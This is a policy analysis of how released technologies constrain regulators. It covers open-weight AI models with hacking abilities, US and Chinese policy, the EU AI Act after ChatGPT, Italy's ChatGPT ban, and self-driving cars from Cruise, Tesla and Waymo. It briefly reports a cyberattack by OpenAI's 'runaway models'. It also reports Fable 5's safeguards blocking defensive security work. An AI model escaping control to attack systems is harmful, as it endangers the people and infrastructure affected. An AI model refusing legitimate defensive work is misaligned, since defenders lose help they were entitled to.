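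A four-month lag is long enough for the restrictions that governments and developers tried in 2026 to be useful. Fable 5 was offline for 18 days, and GPT-5.6 and Gemini 4 Argon each spent about two weeks in limited release, so open models did not make those delays pointless. Anthropic restricted its strongest hacking tools for at least seven months, longer than the lag, but it extended the restrictions to newer models as they appeared, so defenders could keep a lead of several months throughout. The value of that lead depends on how quickly defenders use it. A browser maker can update most of its users within weeks, but a water company may need more than four months to replace old control software.

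### Whether each release justifies the next

Developers can also repeat this argument with each release. Suppose a regulator blocks any model that would add more than 5 units of harm to what existing models already make possible. It would block a model that added 30 units at once but allow ten successive models that added 3 each, for the same total. Each developer could truthfully claim that its own model changed very little. States that expand by seizing small pieces of land make large gains in much the same way.

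A regulator could stop this by measuring harm from a fixed date instead of from the latest release. In the example, it would then block the second model, because that model would bring the total harm to 6 units. That would look unreasonable at the time, because blocking the second model prevents only 3 units of harm and the first can't be recalled. A developer might therefore expect the regulator to give way.

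The sequence is not automatic, because the developer of the first open model to reach a new level can't argue that the ability is already publicly available. Before Zhipu published GLM-5.3, the comparable model was Mythos Preview, which only vetted organisations could use, so criminals could not yet get that ability anywhere.

Chinese developers' next releases are a better test. GLM-5.3 was already free to download, which gave them a good excuse to release equally dangerous models. But Ding and Anderson reported in November that Tencent had reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it and that Moonshot had done something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without its weights. The change followed warnings from Beijing, so a government with authority over the next release can apparently limit it, although it can't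 undo the previous one.

### The American fight over Chinese models

Kimi K3 made Chinese open models an urgent issue in Washington. US officials accused Moonshot of improperly copying American models by distillation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. According to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List in 2025. That list mainly restricts what companies may sell to the listed firm, so it does little to stop anyone from downloading a model. Zhipu is on the list, yet Hugging Face, an American company, used a Zhipu model in July.

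State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* reports that 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir, published a letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" on 24 July. OpenAI and Google joined later. The signatories warned against "premature restrictions" and argued that outsiders may not notice when a closed model fails. Hugging Face's experience that month gave them an example of open models helping defenders. Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models* reports that the company first tried to use Fable 5 to analyse a cyberattack by OpenAI's runaway models. Fable 5's safeguards could not identify its work as defensive, so Hugging Face turned to Zhipu's GLM 5.2 and contained the attack.

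Anthropic did not sign the letter. David Sacks and others accused it of lobbying against Chinese competitors that threatened its business. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that regulators should not let the companies form a "safety cartel". According to The Decoder's summary, The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, even though OpenAI had signed the letter.

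Amodei replied in his July post that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He asked for mandatory safety tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release, along with tighter chip controls and action against distillation. The testing rule would apply equally to all developers but would burden those releasing open models more, because they can't fix faults in copies already published, as they could in a hosted model. This technical difference would exist even if Anthropic had no competitors. The chip and distillation measures are easier to explain by commercial interest, although Amodei justifies them by the danger of authoritarian governments overtaking the United States.

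The signatories have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft and Google sell access to such models through their cloud services. A company's motive is a reason to check its claims, and tests could settle some of the claims on both sides, such as whether wide access to hacking tools helps defenders more than attackers.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the administration had taken no Entity List action over distillation by mid-October. In November, Reuters reported that officials were considering a rule that would make companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes the aim as discouraging use without angering industry or Beijing. Disclosure wouldn't remove any copies of the models, but it would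 reveal more of their use, much of which the House committees had found hard to track.

Federal civilian agencies had already excluded DeepSeek, but the committees wanted broader restrictions. According to the summary of their report in Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, they urged the government to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They compared the situation to Huawei, whose cheap telephone equipment American carriers kept buying after a House committee warned about it in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

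The comparison describes a fait accompli well, but it probably exaggerates how hard the models would be to replace. The committees themselves estimate that replacing a model can take months of work, compared with years for network equipment. A company that rents access to a Chinese model can often switch suppliers by changing its software. A company with its own copy can keep using it if the developer raises prices or stops publishing, so it depends on the developer more for the next version than for the current one. Uren found the report vague about specific risks but praised its proposal to build competitive American open models.

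### Beijing's controls and the developers' motives

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists the thresholds for advanced models, which include 2 trillion parameters, 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, and a place in the world's top ten on relevant rankings. The ranking test partly reflects the "already available" argument, because a model drops out of the top ten once enough better ones exist.

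The draft exempts open-source technology already in the public domain, an acknowledgement that nobody can recall it. For new releases, the government promises streamlined procedures such as automatic licences. The draft would also leave access through websites, apps and programming interfaces uncontrolled, nearly the reverse of the US Commerce Department's decision in June to treat use of Fable 5 as an export. On 22 October an account linked to Chinese state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing (ChinaTechNews, *China won’t stop its AI from going global*, 2026). In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the opinion writer Catherine Thorbecke concluded that Beijing was showing it could shut off the supply, without actually doing so.

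Beijing also has less to lose politically than Washington from restricting a release, since many of the users who would complain are foreigners, but it risks losing the influence it has gained through open models. The House committees quote the State Council's goal of an open-source ecosystem with "international influence" and researchers at a state academy who describe the approach as combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". These quotations are good evidence that Beijing wants influence abroad and that some Chinese researchers see lasting foreign dependence as part of the approach, but weaker evidence of the companies' motives, since companies also have ordinary reasons to give models away.

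The companies' actions and statements suggest that developers released open weights mainly to gain market share. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere told the committees that they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility, so low prices would win customers whether or not anyone meant to constrain a regulator. Some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, which makes sense for a company that gave its model away to gain customers and now wants to charge them. Alibaba withheld its newest weights while Beijing's proposed controls were still a draft, when a company trying mainly to put its models beyond regulators' reach would have had strong reason to publish faster.

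## ChatGPT and the European Union's AI Act

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public as a free "research preview". The European Union had already spent nineteen months on its AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, and the first draft had no rules for the kind of model that ChatGPT ran on. *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023), an article on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, reports that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Legislators took another year to agree on a text, and the rules on models became enforceable only in August 2026.

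### A draft sorted by purpose

An EU law such as the AI Act begins as a proposal from the European Commission. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, each settle on their own version, and the three then negotiate a common text in meetings called trilogues. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, put strict requirements on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and left most others alone.

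The proposed AI Act classified AI systems by their purpose, so it had no category for a model that can write cover letters, screen job applicants and explain medical symptoms. It also did not define general-purpose AI. According to Verfassungsblog, this omission troubled the negotiators until the last weeks of the talks.

Governments had noticed the gap before ChatGPT appeared, so the launch didn't cause everything that followed. The Council worked on the problem through 2022 and adopted its position on 6 December, too soon for ChatGPT to have had much influence. Its text would have required a general-purpose system that customers might put to a high-risk use to meet the high-risk requirements, once the Commission had decided how to apply them. A provider could have avoided these requirements by ruling out every high-risk use in its instructions.

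OpenAI knew about the proposed AI Act when it launched ChatGPT. Time magazine later reported that in 2022 the company had told European officials that its general-purpose systems were not high-risk in themselves. Little else suggests that OpenAI meant the release to influence the law. It would almost certainly have released the same product on the same day if no European law had been planned, and the demand surprised its own staff.

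ChatGPT's effect is easier to see in Parliament, which was still writing its position when ChatGPT became popular. The text it adopted in June 2023, by 499 votes to 28, contained separate duties for "foundation models", the large models on which other products are built. Their developers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks before release and register each model in an EU database. Developers of models that generate text or images would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

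Three weeks before that vote, OpenAI's Sam Altman told reporters in London that the company would try to comply but would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't. He withdrew the remark within days. A threat like this reverses the usual fait accompli, because the company would withdraw the product itself and leave legislators to answer to its users. OpenAI would also have lost one of its largest markets by leaving, which made the threat hard to believe.

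### What France, Germany and the companies wanted

The strongest resistance came from governments in the last weeks of the trilogues. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper in which they argued that the law should regulate uses of AI and leave the underlying models to codes of conduct. Developers would have to publish "model cards", short documents describing a model's capabilities and limitations. The codes would be compulsory, but there would be no sanctions at first.

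France and Germany each had a company to protect, Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Both companies were building their own models and lobbied against binding duties on models. Verfassungsblog adds that industry lobbyists trying to keep such models out of the act encouraged the view that slowing the technology was impossible or unwise.

Mistral's founders started the company only in April 2023, during the rush of investment that followed ChatGPT. The group that came closest to removing the model rules therefore consisted mainly of OpenAI's would-be competitors and their governments, while ChatGPT's users played little part. Launching a product can create opposition to regulation among companies that want to compete with it, even if they have never used it.

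On 8 December 2023, the negotiators reached a deal that kept binding rules. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the law presumes such risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold, and it must adjust the threshold when the technology changes.

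The three governments got part of what they wanted. A code of practice became one way for developers to show they meet the binding duties, and open-source models without systemic risk were exempt from much of the paperwork. Probably very few models on the market that December had passed the threshold, so the heaviest duties applied to OpenAI and perhaps Google but not to Mistral.

### Italy takes ChatGPT offline

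While Parliament was still working on the AI Act, the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, acted against ChatGPT under an older EU privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It gave DeepSeek a similar order two years later.

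The breach prompted the order, but the Garante's main objections concerned how OpenAI had built the product. It said the company had not told people what it did with their data and had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models. ChatGPT also gave false information about real people. OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its own terms excluded children under 13.

OpenAI blocked access from Italy almost at once. On 11 April the Garante set out its conditions for lifting the order, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after about four weeks offline. To get it back, OpenAI made several changes:

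- It published a notice, for users and non-users alike, explaining which data it used for training.
- It gave people in Europe a form to object to that use. They could also ask it to delete false statements about them, though it said it had no technical means of correcting them.
- It asked returning Italian users to confirm that they were adults, or over 13 with a parent's consent, and asked new users for their date of birth.

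In the same week, OpenAI gave users everywhere a setting to keep their conversations out of training, so one national authority's order probably influenced the product in other countries too.

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of professional programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days after ChatGPT was blocked and then recovered, while more people used tools to get round the block. Deputy prime minister Matteo Salvini called the Garante's order disproportionate. But ChatGPT was only four months old, so few Italian institutions can have depended on it, and OpenAI did not organise its users against the Garante as Uber had organised its passengers.

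The Garante had most influence while the service was down. OpenAI made the changes listed above within four weeks, but it was slower to do what the Garante wanted done after the service returned. This included a public information campaign, which the Garante alleged OpenAI never carried out as ordered, according to the judgment in OpenAI's later appeal (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

That allegation was one of several behind the €15 million fine that the Garante decided on in November 2024 and announced in December. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported the Garante's finding that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis. The Garante also accused the company of failing to notify it of the March 2023 breach and of having no system to check users' ages. OpenAI said the fine was nearly twenty times its revenue in Italy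 over the period.

The court in Rome suspended the fine on 21 March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the judges ruled only on jurisdiction and never considered whether OpenAI had broken the law.

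Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule, a company with its main European establishment in one member state answers chiefly to that state's authority. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* notes that OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when the breach happened, so any national authority could act. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary in 2024, before the Garante imposed the fine. The court held that the Garante lost jurisdiction once the subsidiary existed, according to Rijo's summary in *Italian court annuls €15M OpenAI GDPR fine on jurisdictional grounds*.

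OpenAI thus escaped the fine without needing users to defend it. A company of its size has ordinary reasons to open a European office, so opening one is weak evidence that it planned to avoid the Garante. But any foreign developer can do the same during an investigation, and this one took nineteen months from the order to the fine. The Garante's emergency order, issued ten days after the breach, achieved much more than the fine.

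### Products already on the market

Privacy law applied to ChatGPT from its first day, but the AI Act did not, so legislators had to decide how to treat products released before its rules took effect. Article 111 grandfathers these products, either exempting them or giving them more time to comply.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that the Commission proposed in November 2025, has since changed these dates. Parliament passed it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), six days before the high-risk rules would have applied. The table shows the position since then.

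| Type of product | On the market before | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | 2 August 2025 | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk system for a listed use, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | Exempt until its design changes significantly |
| High-risk system built into a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2026) | Exempt until its design changes significantly |
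| System that generates text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Must mark its output as artificial by 2 December 2026 |

The exemption has no end date for most high-risk systems. The act applies to an older system only if its design undergoes "significant changes" after the cut-off, and the Omnibus clarifies that one unit released before then is enough to exempt a whole product line. A company could sell a single copy of a hiring tool on 1 December 2027 and thousands more in 2030 without meeting the high-risk duties, if the first sale was lawful and the design stayed the same. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

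Software seldom stays the same for long, which limits the loophole, but the exemption also gives providers a reason not to fix faults. A provider may lose it by redesigning a biased hiring tool to make it fairer, but keeps it by leaving the bias in place. Much will depend on how strictly regulators and courts interpret "significant".

Article 111 gives models extra time to comply instead of an open-ended exemption, and it has no "significant change" test for them. A new version's treatment therefore depends on whether it counts as the same model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, address this question. As quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, they treat a model's life as beginning with the large pre-training run, the long first stage in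 which it learns from an enormous body of data.

According to *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, any later work a developer does on its model, including further training after release, counts as part of the same model. On that reading, a developer could keep improving a model released in July 2025 and still have until August 2027 to comply for every version. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* notes that a modified model clearly gets the extra time if both it and the original came out before the cut-off.

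Nobody outside the company can tell from a product's name whether its model came from a new pre-training run. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models, therefore has to ask the developer.

The Omnibus attributes the postponement to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Those were failures of preparation on the regulators' side, so no developer forced the delay by releasing a product. But the delay gives companies 16 more months to get hiring tools and similar systems into the exempt group, and two more years for systems inside regulated products. For the rule on marking AI-generated output, legislators did consider the market, giving older systems four extra months so that providers could adapt "without disrupting the market".

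### Did companies hurry to beat the date?

Under the AI Act, companies could gain time to comply by releasing a model just before the cut-off date. The developer of a model that reached the European market on 1 August 2025 had two years to comply, while the developer of one that arrived two days later had to comply immediately. In practice, early release gained a developer only the second year, because the Commission could not investigate or fine model developers until 2 August 2026.

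The value of that year depends on how long people keep using the model. If use halves every six months, about 20 per cent of the model's use over its first two years falls in the second year, compared with half if use stays level. Developers who keep updating the same model get closer to half, because the updates have the same deadline as the original.

If the incentive was strong, major launches should have bunched in late July 2025. These are some of the largest around the date:

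| Launch | Model | Distance from the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | Grok 4 (xAI) | 24 days before |
| 11 July | Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 22 days before |
| 28 July | GLM-4.5 (Zhipu) | 5 days before |
| 5 August | Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 3 days after |
| 5 August | gpt-oss (OpenAI) | 3 days after |
| 7 August | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 5 days after |

OpenAI showed no sign of rushing to meet the cutoff. It released its most important model in two years five days too late to qualify for the extra time, and a company that cared much about that time would have tried hard to launch a week earlier. It also released gpt-oss, its open-weight model, after the cutoff.

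Six launches are too few to settle the matter, and the dates are for worldwide launches, which don't always match a model's arrival in Europe. Some of these companies may also have had nothing to gain from launching before the cut-off. Opus 4.1 was an update to a model from May, so it may count as the same model under the guidelines, and the same would be true of GPT-5 if OpenAI built it on an earlier pre-training run. OpenAI had also said in July that it would sign the code of practice, and the European Commission had promised signatories a cooperative first year. The guidelines appeared only fifteen days before the cut-off, too late to reschedule a major launch around them.

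Bunching is more likely among high-risk systems because their exemption is open-ended and a single early sale secures it. The time to look for it will be the autumn of 2027.

### The return of GPT-4o

The launch of GPT-5 also showed how attached people can become to one model. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model for over a year, with GPT-5. Many users complained that the new model was colder, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Within about a day Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and it returned within days.

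These users still had ChatGPT, and the replacement model did better on most tests. The earlier discussion of open-weight models assumed that honest users lose little from a rollback if they can easily switch to something similar. The protests suggest that they can lose more than that, at least when they use a model for company as well as for work.

OpenAI had good reason to give way, since bringing the model back was easy and unhappy subscribers could cancel. A regulator would have faced the same complaints without losing income. The volume of complaints was a poor guide to how many people were complaining. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. People protested again, but OpenAI did not reverse its decision, so the first protest had kept the model available for six more months.

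Attachment can also be part of the harm. Critics worried about people who treated GPT-4o as a confidant. If a regulator shared this worry, the users who suffered most from a rollback would be among those it was trying to protect. In the model of the regulator's choice, heavy emotional dependence would raise both the harm per user and the loss from a rollback.

GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so Article 111 of the AI Act gave OpenAI until August 2027 to make it comply. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT before the Commission could fine anyone under the act.

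### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Act's duties on models had applied for a year before the Commission could investigate breaches or order corrections (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Since 2 August 2026 it can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In the spring it could only ask Anthropic for access to Mythos, but it can now demand access to models under its supervision.

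The AI Office has few people to use its powers. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for supervising models by 2030.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable because his firm represents model developers in the EU and dealt with the requests directly.

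One set of questions covered safety, outside testing and how developers monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. Some of these companies may have had only older models, which have until 2027 to comply. Even so, the number of companies suggests that the duties had limited effect during the year they went unenforced. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the office can evaluate a model itself.

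It has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models. These channels may improve observability more than the formal requests do, because the requests depend on the developer's own answers.

In one area, the EU introduced a new ban on products already in use. The Omnibus prohibits AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and legislators cited the "widespread use" of such systems as a reason. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover. On the same day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep these apps off their services.

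Article 111 does not exempt systems released earlier from this ban, and providers had about four months' notice before it applied. A general-purpose image generator can stay on the market if its safeguards are good enough, but its provider must respond if it learns of a way around them. How much the provider must do depends partly on how it released the system, because open-source developers can't change copies already downloaded.

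### What the release did to the law

ChatGPT's launch strengthened the act's coverage of models. Parliament proposed duties for foundation model providers after the launch, and the final law kept binding rules even though three of the EU's largest governments opposed them. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, since the Council had already written rules for general-purpose systems. But those rules depended on what customers might do with a system, and a provider could avoid them with a line in its instructions. It is hard to imagine the Council agreeing to require tests of the most powerful models for their own risks if ChatGPT had not made those models famous.

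The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, which the Commission proposed in 2021, now start in December 2027 at the earliest. The rules on general-purpose models were not in that proposal, but they took effect on schedule in 2025 and became enforceable a year later. Public attention to ChatGPT and its successors may have made these rules harder to postpone, although the rules also needed fewer technical standards and no new national authorities.

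ChatGPT's release weakened the law in two ways. First, it set off an investment boom that gave France and Germany AI companies to defend. The two governments' opposition made a code of practice the main route to compliance and helped spare smaller developers the heaviest duties. Second, models were already in wide use when the rules arrived, so legislators gave existing ones two more years to comply. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not regulate general-purpose models at all, so neither effect took away a power it had asked for then.

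The EU lost the chance to examine ChatGPT before its public release. Under the current AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the systemic-risk threshold, which can be well before release. The Commission can then ask questions early, but the developer does not need its approval to launch.

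## Self-driving cars: Cruise and Tesla

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, needed permission from two California agencies before it could charge passengers for rides in driverless cars. Tesla needed neither agency's permission to sell software that steers, accelerates and brakes, because the law treats that software as a driver aid. Cruise lost its permits 75 days after winning its widest approval. Tesla's software is still in use, although federal regulators have made the company change it several times.

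### Who counts as the driver

The distinction comes from a scale drawn up by SAE International, an engineering association. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a person must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. At Level 3, the car watches the road in certain conditions and asks the person to take over when it needs help. At Level 4, the car can drive with nobody inside as long as it stays within a set area. Cruise's driverless cars were at Level 4.

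California treats a car as autonomous only at Level 3 or above. A Level 2 car might handle a junction as well as a driverless one, but its owner doesn't need a permit because a human driver remains responsible.

Companies above that line deal with two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry passengers in it. A company needs a DMV permit to get one from the CPUC, and must keep the DMV permit in good standing (CPUC, 2023). The DMV can therefore suspend its permit and end a taxi service that both agencies have approved.

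### San Francisco's objections

In the summer of 2023, Cruise could charge for driverless rides only in parts of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Cruise and Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, asked the CPUC to let them charge throughout the city at any hour.

In a letter of 31 May quoted by Transport Topics (2023), city officials objected that the cars relied on "developmental technology that is not ready for unconstrained commercial deployment". Some cars had stalled and blocked traffic, and others had driven into fire scenes. ABC7 News' *Cruise, Waymo get green light to give paid rides 24/7* reports that the commission delayed its vote twice while it sought better data on such incidents. Hope (2023) wrote in *Cruise, Waymo Get OK for Self-Driving Taxi Fleets in San Francisco* that approval had looked like a "fait accompli" when the commission published its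 draft decisions in May, but that the opposition made it much harder to win.

The commission approved both requests on 10 August by three votes to one. Commissioner John Reynolds admitted the commission did not yet have the data to compare driverless cars with human drivers, but he believed the cars could make the roads safer. San Francisco asked the commission to put the decisions on hold, according to *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

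Both companies could already offer free driverless rides across the city at all hours, so refusing to let them charge fares would have left the cars on the streets. Earlier approvals had left only the question of fares to decide. This resembles an advance in small steps, except that the companies asked for permission each time. The city faced something close to a fait accompli, because the power to refuse belonged to the state.

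### The collision and the end of Cruise's service

The DMV had allowed Cruise to operate 300 driverless cars in San Francisco. NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023) reports that the DMV halved that number later in August after one of the cars collided with a fire engine.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her 20 feet.

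Cruise staff met state officials the next day. In its suspension order, the DMV said that the video they showed ended when the car first stopped, and that nobody from Cruise mentioned what the car did next. The department learned about it from another government agency and received the full footage on 13 October. Cruise disputed this account. Lawyers the company hired to investigate concluded that its staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection and hadn't pointed out the dragging. On either account, Cruise knew about the dragging and did not tell the officials in the meeting.

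On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing with immediate effect. The *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) listed four legal grounds. Three concerned the danger of the cars or the testing. The fourth was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, which is a reason to suspend a permit even if the cars drive safely. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver.

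Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless service in every other city. In 2024 it agreed to pay $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, over incomplete crash reports, and $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false one. Losing the permits did far more damage than these payments, which were trivial for a subsidiary of General Motors, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

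There is little sign that Cruise meant its launch to limit the regulators' choices, since it applied for each permit and waited for the answer. Regulators could also reverse the launch easily, because Cruise had at most a few hundred cars in San Francisco, its passengers could take another taxi, and no one else had built a business on the service. Cruise's failure to share the video, deliberate or not, was a different kind of problem, because it left the DMV with less information about the service just when it had to decide whether to stop it.

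### Waymo and the freeway ban

Waymo is now the largest driverless taxi company in the United States. According to The Verge's *California gives Waymo the green light to expand robotaxi operations*, the CPUC put Waymo's expansion on hold in early 2024 after protests from San Francisco agencies, then approved it the following month without the hearings that Los Angeles had requested. By November 2026 the company was providing more than half a million trips a week. It had more than 1,000 cars in Los Angeles alone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

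The DMV adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026. According to *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test its cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply for deployment. It must also report system failures, hard braking and the miles its cars travel. The DMV can now limit a company's fleet size, or where, how fast or in what weather its cars drive, instead of suspending the whole permit.

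On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, and a day later another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, reports that the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in the state starting 11 November. Waymo had already stopped its freeway rides in May over similar incidents, recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software fix, and resumed the rides in late July.

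Waymo said its cars caused no injuries or collisions on US 101 this time, but it also suspended freeway rides in its other markets while continuing service on ordinary streets. The ban will last until the company shows that its cars can recognise construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

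### How Tesla avoided the permits

Tesla began letting selected owners use "Full Self-Driving Beta" on city streets in October 2020. It widened access in stages, and by late 2022 anyone in North America who had paid for the package could turn it on. Tesla told the California DMV in 2020 that the feature was a Level 2 system and would remain one, so it needed no permit.

The classification is accurate because drivers do have to supervise the software, but the name implied that they didn't. In December 2025 the DMV adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's marketing of its driver assistance was misleading, and threatened to suspend the company's licence to sell cars for 30 days. Tesla changed its wording and kept the licence.

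Tesla owners' driving also gave the company experience of public roads on a huge scale, which Cruise and Waymo had to obtain with their own test cars. Newsmax's *Tesla Yet to Advance California Robotaxi Permits* (2026) reports that Waymo logged more than 13 million test miles and won seven approvals between 2014 and 2023. Tesla has recorded 562 test miles with California since 2016, and none after 2019.

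This looks more like a choice of legal category than a plan to make regulators give in. Federal regulators never had the power to approve the software before its release. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA acts if it later finds a defect.

### Recalls without a trip to the garage

When a car has a safety defect, American law requires the manufacturer to recall it, even if the repair is a software update that the car downloads overnight. Tesla has carried out several recalls of its driver assistance this way, including these three:

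| Date | Vehicles | Fault | What the update did |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | 53,822 | Full Self-Driving Beta could roll through stop signs | Removed the rolling stops |
| February 2023 | 362,758 | The same feature could break traffic rules at junctions and in changing speed zones | Changed its behaviour in four situations |
| December 2023 | About 2 million | Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system, did too little to keep drivers attentive | Added warnings and checks on the driver |

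Tesla gives the history of the second recall in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023). NHTSA raised its concerns on 25 January 2023 and asked for a recall. After numerous meetings, Tesla agreed on 7 February "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". The company knew of 18 possibly related warranty claims and no related injuries or deaths. Fortune (2023) called the recall the most serious action yet against the carmaker, but negotiations took only 13 days and owners did not have to give up their cars.

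*Full self-driving software may cause crash* (2023), an entry in a recall database that uses federal figures, lists 96.5 per cent of the cars as fixed. Recalls that need a garage visit usually fix a far smaller share. Updating 362,758 cars also takes little more work than updating a thousand, so the number of users hardly matters here, though in the earlier model it can make a complete rollback too disruptive.

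The manufacturer designs such a fix, which may prevent only a small part of the harm. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the December 2023 update worked, because crashes had continued. In October 2025 the agency began investigating reports that cars using Full Self-Driving had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road. *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026) reports that the investigation covered 2.9 million vehicles and that the number of complaints had risen from 58 to 62 by December.

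The red-light problems resemble the junction problems of early 2023. Tesla may not have solved those, or a later software version may have introduced new ones. Frequent updates make faults easy to correct, but they also mean that the software on the road may differ from the version a regulator examined a few months earlier.

### What regulators could see

Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain serious crashes in which driver assistance or automated driving was in use shortly before the impact. Without that order, the agency would depend on complaints and police reports, which often don't record whether the software was on.

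The public has less information about crashes than NHTSA does. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three fatal American crashes from federal filings, but redactions limited what they could learn. A crash count is also a poor measure of risk without the distance travelled. California now collects mileage for its permit holders, but that system does not cover Tesla owners' everyday driving.

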